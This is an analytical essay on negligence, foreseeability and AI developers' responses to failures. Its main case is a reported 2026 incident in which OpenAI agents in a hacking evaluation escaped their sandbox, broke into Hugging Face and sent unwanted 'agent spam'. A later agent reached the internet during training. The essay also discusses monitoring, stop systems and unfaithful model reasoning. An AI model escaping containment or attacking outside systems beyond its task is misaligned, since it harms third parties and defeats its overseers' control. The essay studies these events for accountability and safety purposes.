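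Matthias and his critics are partly talking about different levels of detail. Nobody can predict everything a learning machine will do, as Matthias says, but his critics are right that somebody can often predict the kind of harm. Negligence usually requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, so most AI failures leave no responsibility gap. A gap may remain when a machine does a kind of harm that nobody had reason to imagine, because it would be hard to blame anyone. Strict liability could still make the developer pay, as it does the tiger's owner, but the victim's family might feel that payment without fault leaves nobody responsible.

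As a legal test, the argument that a failure was foreseeable because the system was known to be unpredictable is as broad as it was for Tay. A court that accepted it would no longer need to ask what developers knew, which would in effect be strict liability. Some people would welcome strict liability, but they should argue for it openly.

Rane proposes a middle course in which courts would presume that AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior, and that people should not use AI for decisions that could do significant harm. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing what it knows about the model's behavior, having independent testers try it on a representative sample of real uses, releasing data that others can check, and requiring a review before anyone adapts a tested model to a new use. This would give developers a reason to look for problems. Rane thinks they lack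 one now, although they are best able to find the problems.

A developer could pass an honest test of representative uses and still harm many people through rare failures. Rane would also have courts ask whether a human could override an unreasonable decision by the AI system. The ability to override should not settle liability on its own. In the Tesla case, McGee could have braked, but Tesla had reason to expect that some drivers would not be watching.

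Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts use the AI system itself as evidence, examining how it pursued goals, what it predicted, and what safeguards it had as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. The purpose is to trace responsibility back to people without making the system a legal person. If an agent wrote, before entering an outside company's network, that the network was probably real, its developer could hardly claim that no available information pointed to that possibility.

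A prediction that a system made seconds before an accident shows what the system could have acted on, and perhaps that engineers should have designed it to stop or call for help, but not what the company's managers could have known before the launch. To show that, an investigator would need similar predictions in the records of earlier tests, and evidence that somebody could have found them with reasonable effort. A system's outputs can also be misleading. Because the software in Uber's car never classified the woman as a pedestrian, a court that looked only at the classification might conclude that there was nothing to foresee.

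A model's written reasoning may also mislead. Rane cites research by Turpin and colleagues in which language models gave persuasive explanations that did not match the real reasons for their answers. A logged statement that an action is risky is therefore better evidence of what information was available than of why the agent acted.

### Whether liability keeps warnings off paper

The best evidence against a company is often what its own staff wrote, which gives companies a reason to put less in writing. In the ChatGPT cases, the families' lawyers are likely to ask for internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to National Law Review.

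The lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, show how a company's own records can be used against it. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" before the attack on February 10, 2026. In April, families filed seven suits alleging that the company was negligent because it did not report her to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Further suits allege that executives responsible for public relations overruled the safety team's recommendation to report her. OpenAI disputes these claims about its internal decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026).

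If OpenAI had never looked for dangerous accounts, the families would have had a harder case to make. A court should also ask how many other accounts the company flagged for violence, and how many of those users later hurt someone.

A written warning can also increase the damages a defendant owes after losing a lawsuit. A defendant who should have known about a danger may have to compensate the victims, but one who did know and carried on is more likely to face punitive damages as well. Punitive damages made up most of the award against Tesla. An executive who thinks only about the next lawsuit might therefore prefer that employees raise concerns in person rather than in writing.

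But not knowing is a poor defense if finding out would have been easy. In the Hand example, suppose the company thinks the probability of the loss is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%. The average, 1.25%, gives an expected loss of $125,000, so the company has a duty to take the $100,000 precaution even before it learns which figure is right. It can't refuse to run a test and then claim the lower figure.

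Records can help a defendant too. OpenAI relies on Adam Raine's chat history to argue that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to help. A company that wrote down its estimate of 0.5%, with the reasons, can show a jury better evidence than an engineer's memory. The jurors may still think the estimate was too low, but they can see how the company judged the danger before the accident. A company that expects to make defensible decisions should therefore want good records, while one that expects to overrule its safety staff has a stronger incentive to avoid them.

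We don't know which effect is larger among AI developers. The published warnings come from companies whose employees wrote their concerns down, and concerns raised only in conversation seldom reach a court or a newspaper.

One response is to protect the person who gives the warning. Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, has prohibited developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage safety risks and who report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the company's response. This makes it harder for a manager to let a warning stall, as happened at Babcock and Wilcox, and it leaves a dated record. But the law protects only the employee, so a cautious company lawyer may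 fear the record as much as before.

Aviation and medicine also partly protect the report itself. American pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally does not penalize them. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send analyses of errors to special safety organizations. Lawyers usually can't obtain those analyses for a malpractice case, though they can still obtain the patient's medical records.

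The hospital rule may keep secret an analysis that would help an injured patient's case. That seems a reasonable compromise as long as the underlying facts remain available. An equivalent rule for AI could protect a team's frank discussion of a near miss but not the logs, the test results, or the message that first reported the problem. If it protected the message too, a company could hide a warning it had ignored by filing it with an organization the rule covers.

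Under the new European directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This discourages companies from hiding documents but is less effective when the documents were never written.

SB 53 is also narrow, mainly protecting warnings about catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law might protect an employee who wrote that OpenAI was not monitoring its agents during hacking tests, but almost certainly not a tester who thought that an update to GPT-4o felt "slightly off".

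## What different explanations do to later safety work

A company has to decide within days or weeks of a failure what to repair and when to resume work. One hypothesis is that the company's explanation of the failure affects those decisions. On this hypothesis, a company that calls the failure unforeseeable will make narrow repairs or pay for research, while one that says people ignored a warning will change who has the authority to stop work, how staff report concerns, and how many people work on safety.

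The hypothesis is plausible because each remedy fits its explanation. If nobody had any sign of the danger, the company can only close the gap it has found and try to learn more, since a better reporting channel would not have helped. But if a tester's message sat unread in a manager's inbox, the company already had the knowledge and did not need research to get it.

This fit also makes the hypothesis hard to test. If companies described their failures accurately, the facts would determine both the explanation and the remedy, and we would see the same pattern even if the explanation had no influence. A company may also choose its remedy first and write an explanation to match. The explanation has an effect of its own only if a different explanation of the same failure would have led the company to choose a different remedy.

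### Evidence from other industries

Research on how organizations learn from failure mostly measures the failures themselves, not how people described them. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organizations around the world that launch rockets into orbit. They estimated how an organization's earlier successes and failures affected its chance of failing at the next launch. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

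Madsen and Desai's result suggests that a failure gets attention whether people call it a freak accident or a missed warning. They did not examine how the builders of lost rockets explained the losses. But people first have to count the event as a failure. NASA counted shuttle flights that returned with damaged seals as successes, so it may have learned less from them than from a lost rocket.

Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee (2004) come closer to the hypothesis in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*. They compared voluntary recalls with those the government had forced, using all recalls between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. Companies' later forced recalls fell more after voluntary recalls than after forced ones. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this at least partly to companies learning less deeply from recalls they had not chosen.

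Haunschild and Rhee measured who decided on a recall, not what the company said about the cause. A voluntary recall does resemble admitting a mistake, since the company has in a sense accepted responsibility for the defect. A carmaker that gets used to acting early may also have fewer forced recalls because it acts before the regulator does, even if its cars are no safer.

Organizations can also lose what they have learned. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied shipyards that built cargo ships in the Second World War, and estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its production knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, 3.2% would be left after a year without new experience. Peter Thompson later reanalyzed the program and found much less forgetting. Knowing how to weld a hull quickly is different from remembering why a safety rule exists, so we can't use either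 estimate to predict how long an AI company will remember a break-in.

NASA is a better guide because investigators of its accidents did describe missed warnings. After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of the agency, and NASA created one, as the hypothesis predicts. But the board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003 concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. The explanation may have led NASA to reorganize without much change in how people decided whether to launch.

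A few studies examine how the event is described. In the near-miss experiments, people took more precautions when the account emphasized how close they had come to harm. Michael Morris and Paul Moore (2000), in *The Lessons We (Don't) Learn*, studied pilots' written reports of close calls. Pilots who wrote about what they could have done better tended to draw more useful lessons. Pilots who answered to an organization were less likely than private pilots to write this way.

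"If only I had" thoughts help people prevent another accident, but they can also increase hindsight bias, which can make people worse at judging the accident that already happened. These studies also involve individuals, whereas how a company fixes a problem depends on budgets, managers and competitors as well as on the wording of a report.

### Competing accounts of the break-in

*Crisis Exploitation* (Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, 2009) examined 15 crises in which officials and their critics competed to explain what had happened. Each side tried to avoid blame and promote the policies it preferred. The paper calls this a "framing contest" and argues that its outcome helps determine whether officials keep their jobs and whether policies change. The cases came from politics, and 15 are too few to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the crisis. But a very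 similar contest followed the Hugging Face break-in.

Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argued that an "unprecedented event" deserved "an unprecedented response", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defenses and to release the details of the hack. OpenAI had also called the incident unprecedented, so calling a failure new doesn't always reduce what people demand. Still, as the hypothesis predicts, he asked for resources and information rather than changes in who could stop a test.

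Three state lawmakers called the incident a "warning shot", as OpenAI had, but wanted a different response. They asked the leading AI companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development, with outsiders verifying that each company kept to it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three had already written AI safety laws, and one of them, Daniel Didech of Illinois, wrote the first state law to require outside safety auditors. They probably wanted more outside checks before the break-in, which gave them a new argument.

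In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI used the incident to argue for rules that would cover its competitors too. It wrote that its investigations show why the whole industry needs stronger standards, and asked governments to require developers and users of AI to secure their systems. The inference is reasonable because other developers had similar incidents, but it also makes the failure look less like OpenAI's own.

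Other commentators disagreed about what had failed. The computer scientist Cal Newport blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness" and saw no "rogue" agent, since the agents were taking a hacking test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticized OpenAI for considering the problem "mostly prosaic". In an earlier post, *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he had argued that better infrastructure would not be enough because OpenAI needed to fix how it trains models, which nobody knew how to do.

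Newport's explanation suggests repairs to a test and Mowshowitz's suggests research, but neither draws much attention to managers. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on the models' behavior may end up helping OpenAI defend itself. It calls for the official inquiries to examine how the company designed the test and what its managers decided. This criticism is fair with regard to blame, but "misaligned" can also describe the agents accurately. An investigator can ask both why the agents attacked another company and why nobody was watching them.

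### From a security problem to misalignment

OpenAI changed its explanation of the break-in between July and September. It published its first statement under the heading "Security". It later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had "initially understood" the break-in "primarily as a security issue", and had since come to see that the models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

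The first remedies were security measures. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also locked away the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage.

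By August 26, when it published its technical report, OpenAI was giving several explanations for the break-in and had remedies for each.

| Explanation | Remedies OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| The sandbox and network were too weak | Stronger isolation, less internet access, better security logs, and constant testing by OpenAI's own models |
| The models were misaligned | Training them to stop at impossible tasks and distrust unauthorized instructions, and grading how they complete a task as well as whether they do |
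| Staff mishandled early warnings | Clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it |

The remedies fit the explanations, as the hypothesis predicts, but the order of events suggests that the published explanation did not produce the remedy. OpenAI announced a change in authority on August 18, eight days before it admitted mishandling the early warnings. Its safety, security and research teams were now expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. Managers may already have known about the missed warnings by then, so their private explanation could still have influenced the change.

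One of the most effective remedies apparently already existed. In August, OpenAI reported results from a new test of how often its agents try to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents worked with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI had not used these protections in the July tests, though it could have done so without new research.

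The change from "security" to "misalignment" may have most clearly affected what OpenAI searched for. An investigator looking for security breaches would probably ignore an agent that merely posted unwanted text on a website. By September, OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity for both break-ins and cases like this, which it called "agent spam". It notified dozens of outside parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). But the company may instead have adopted the broader explanation after finding the broader range of cases.

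### Two pauses and a delayed model

OpenAI announced the first pause on August 18. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success on practice tasks, for its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behavior.

The Hugging Face break-in was only one of OpenAI's reasons for pausing. On August 7, OpenAI had concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules. Astra had not taken part in the break-in. On September 1, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and said that it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI might therefore have paused even without the break-in.

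The second pause followed another escape on September 20, when an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1, looked for the cause, and added two independent layers of protection, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

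This incident offers a rare comparison with OpenAI's response in July. In July, agents regained internet access on the 8th, and OpenAI did not connect its models with the attack on Hugging Face until the 20th. In September, its monitors detected the agent within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. The response was much faster, but stopping the work still took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI had announced for its most severe alerts. It is unclear whether this alert was in that category.

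One quick detection does not show that the monitoring usually works. We know about the September escape because the monitors caught it, and the comparison would leave out any escapes they missed. The September escape was also milder, but after an unusually bad incident the next one will probably be milder even if the company changes nothing.

On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. A month earlier, the company had identified persistence at impossible tasks as one cause of the break-in. This suggests that the explanation influenced a release decision, which is a more substantial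 step than a promise.

### Safety cases and a faster way to stop

On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze than airplanes.

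If the writers of a safety case record, before training begins, what they think might go wrong and why they consider the precautions sufficient, investigators could check after a failure whether the company had foreseen it. A safety case that only listed reasons for confidence would help less. OpenAI, for example, had tested its sandbox before July and could have cited those tests as evidence that the sandbox was safe.

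In November, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out. It also monitors everything these models do in research, including the kind of testing that nobody was monitoring in July.

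OpenAI also built a central system for stopping research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene by a person or an automatic monitor, and stops the output even if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to reach that decision, whereas the two and a half hours in the September incident included the time people spent working out what had happened.

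On June 27, the on-call staff advised letting the test continue. New rules about who must stop a run, or automatic stopping, might have changed that, but a faster switch would not have. OpenAI now stops work automatically if its monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, so staff no longer make the decision in at least that situation.

### What outsiders can verify

Most of these measures are announcements, and OpenAI has published few figures on how much it spends on them. The main exception is its estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. But outsiders can't calculate the total cost of monitoring because OpenAI has not published how much activity it monitors.

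The company also wrote that it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many or for how long. Anthropic said how many engineers it moved, although that effort began before it knew about its own incidents. At OpenAI, the staff changes that outsiders could see were mostly departures. By mid-August, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its former head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

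Delays are better evidence than announcements because they cost money. The August pause lasted two weeks and the September one eleven days, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what the company stopped. A delayed release is easier to verify because customers can see that the product isn't out. But a company can also delay a product for other reasons, such as doubts about its quality.

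OpenAI had several such reasons in these months. Axios reported that it and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that needs its computers for customers gives up less by pausing training, but this shortage came after the first pause.

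Political pressure was growing too. Semafor reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to pause AI development, while Representative Ro Khanna proposed certifying new models and creating criminal penalties for companies. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The timing may be a coincidence, but it means we can't attribute the delay only to the company's understanding of the break-in.

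Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic can't show whether a company's explanation of a failure affects its later safety work, because the two companies also differed in other ways. Both found that their agents had broken into outside systems. In August, OpenAI paused some training, while Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic was then still describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, which would fit the hypothesis. But its incidents were also less severe, and Astra's hacking ability had given OpenAI a separate reason to pause.

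We also depend on the companies for most of the evidence. OpenAI wrote the account of what went wrong, chose the remedies, and reported whether they worked. It could be right about all of this, but a company under investigation has reason to describe its repairs as a direct response to what it learned.

### Independent investigations and records of near misses

Soon after the disclosure in July, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record serious misbehavior by agents and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents of such misbehavior in its May report.

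METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning developed, whether particular training runs encouraged the behavior, and whether the planned repairs would address the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. In the most thorough investigations, they might retrain a model without some of the training data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it also suggests shorter ones that could establish the basic facts sooner.

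An investigation of this kind could test an explanation as well as record it. If a model trained without certain tasks no longer broke out of its sandbox, the company would have good evidence that those tasks contributed, and could stop using them. But this would not show whether anyone had warned the company. METR's questions are mainly about the agents' motives and training. Investigators would also have to interview staff to find out who saw the June alert, what they thought it meant, and who had the authority to stop the test. They would need messages from the time to check the answers.

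The main objection to outside investigations is that they would discourage companies from disclosing failures. A company that reports an incident might face months of interviews and a critical report that it might have avoided by keeping quiet. The METR and Redwood investigators also worried about this. Haunschild and Rhee's finding gives the objection some support, because companies may respond defensively to outside demands and learn less.

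Records of near misses have a similar problem. Suppose two developers each have 40 near misses a year, and one records all of them while the other records five. Anyone who compares the two totals will think the more honest developer is eight times as dangerous. A company that expects this will be tempted to stop looking for near misses, or to define them narrowly.

The objection is strongest if investigations are voluntary and only companies that come forward face them. Staying quiet would be less of an advantage if the law required every large developer to keep records and let outsiders check them. The carmakers' recalls were voluntary, but the law allowed the government to order them. Similarly, an AI company could investigate first and have independent researchers review the result, and a regulator could order an outside inquiry if the company refused or investigated badly. Protecting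 honest reports of near misses, as aviation does, would also help.

OpenAI has adopted part of this idea voluntarily. It now investigates any safeguard failure, even one that caused no harm, and any employee can propose that the company make an incident public. If staff disagree, an internal safety group decides, so an employee who thinks the company is hiding a warning can't force it to publish.

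If OpenAI had kept and shared such records before the break-in, an investigator could have read why staff let the June test continue and compared that alert with those that led to no incident.
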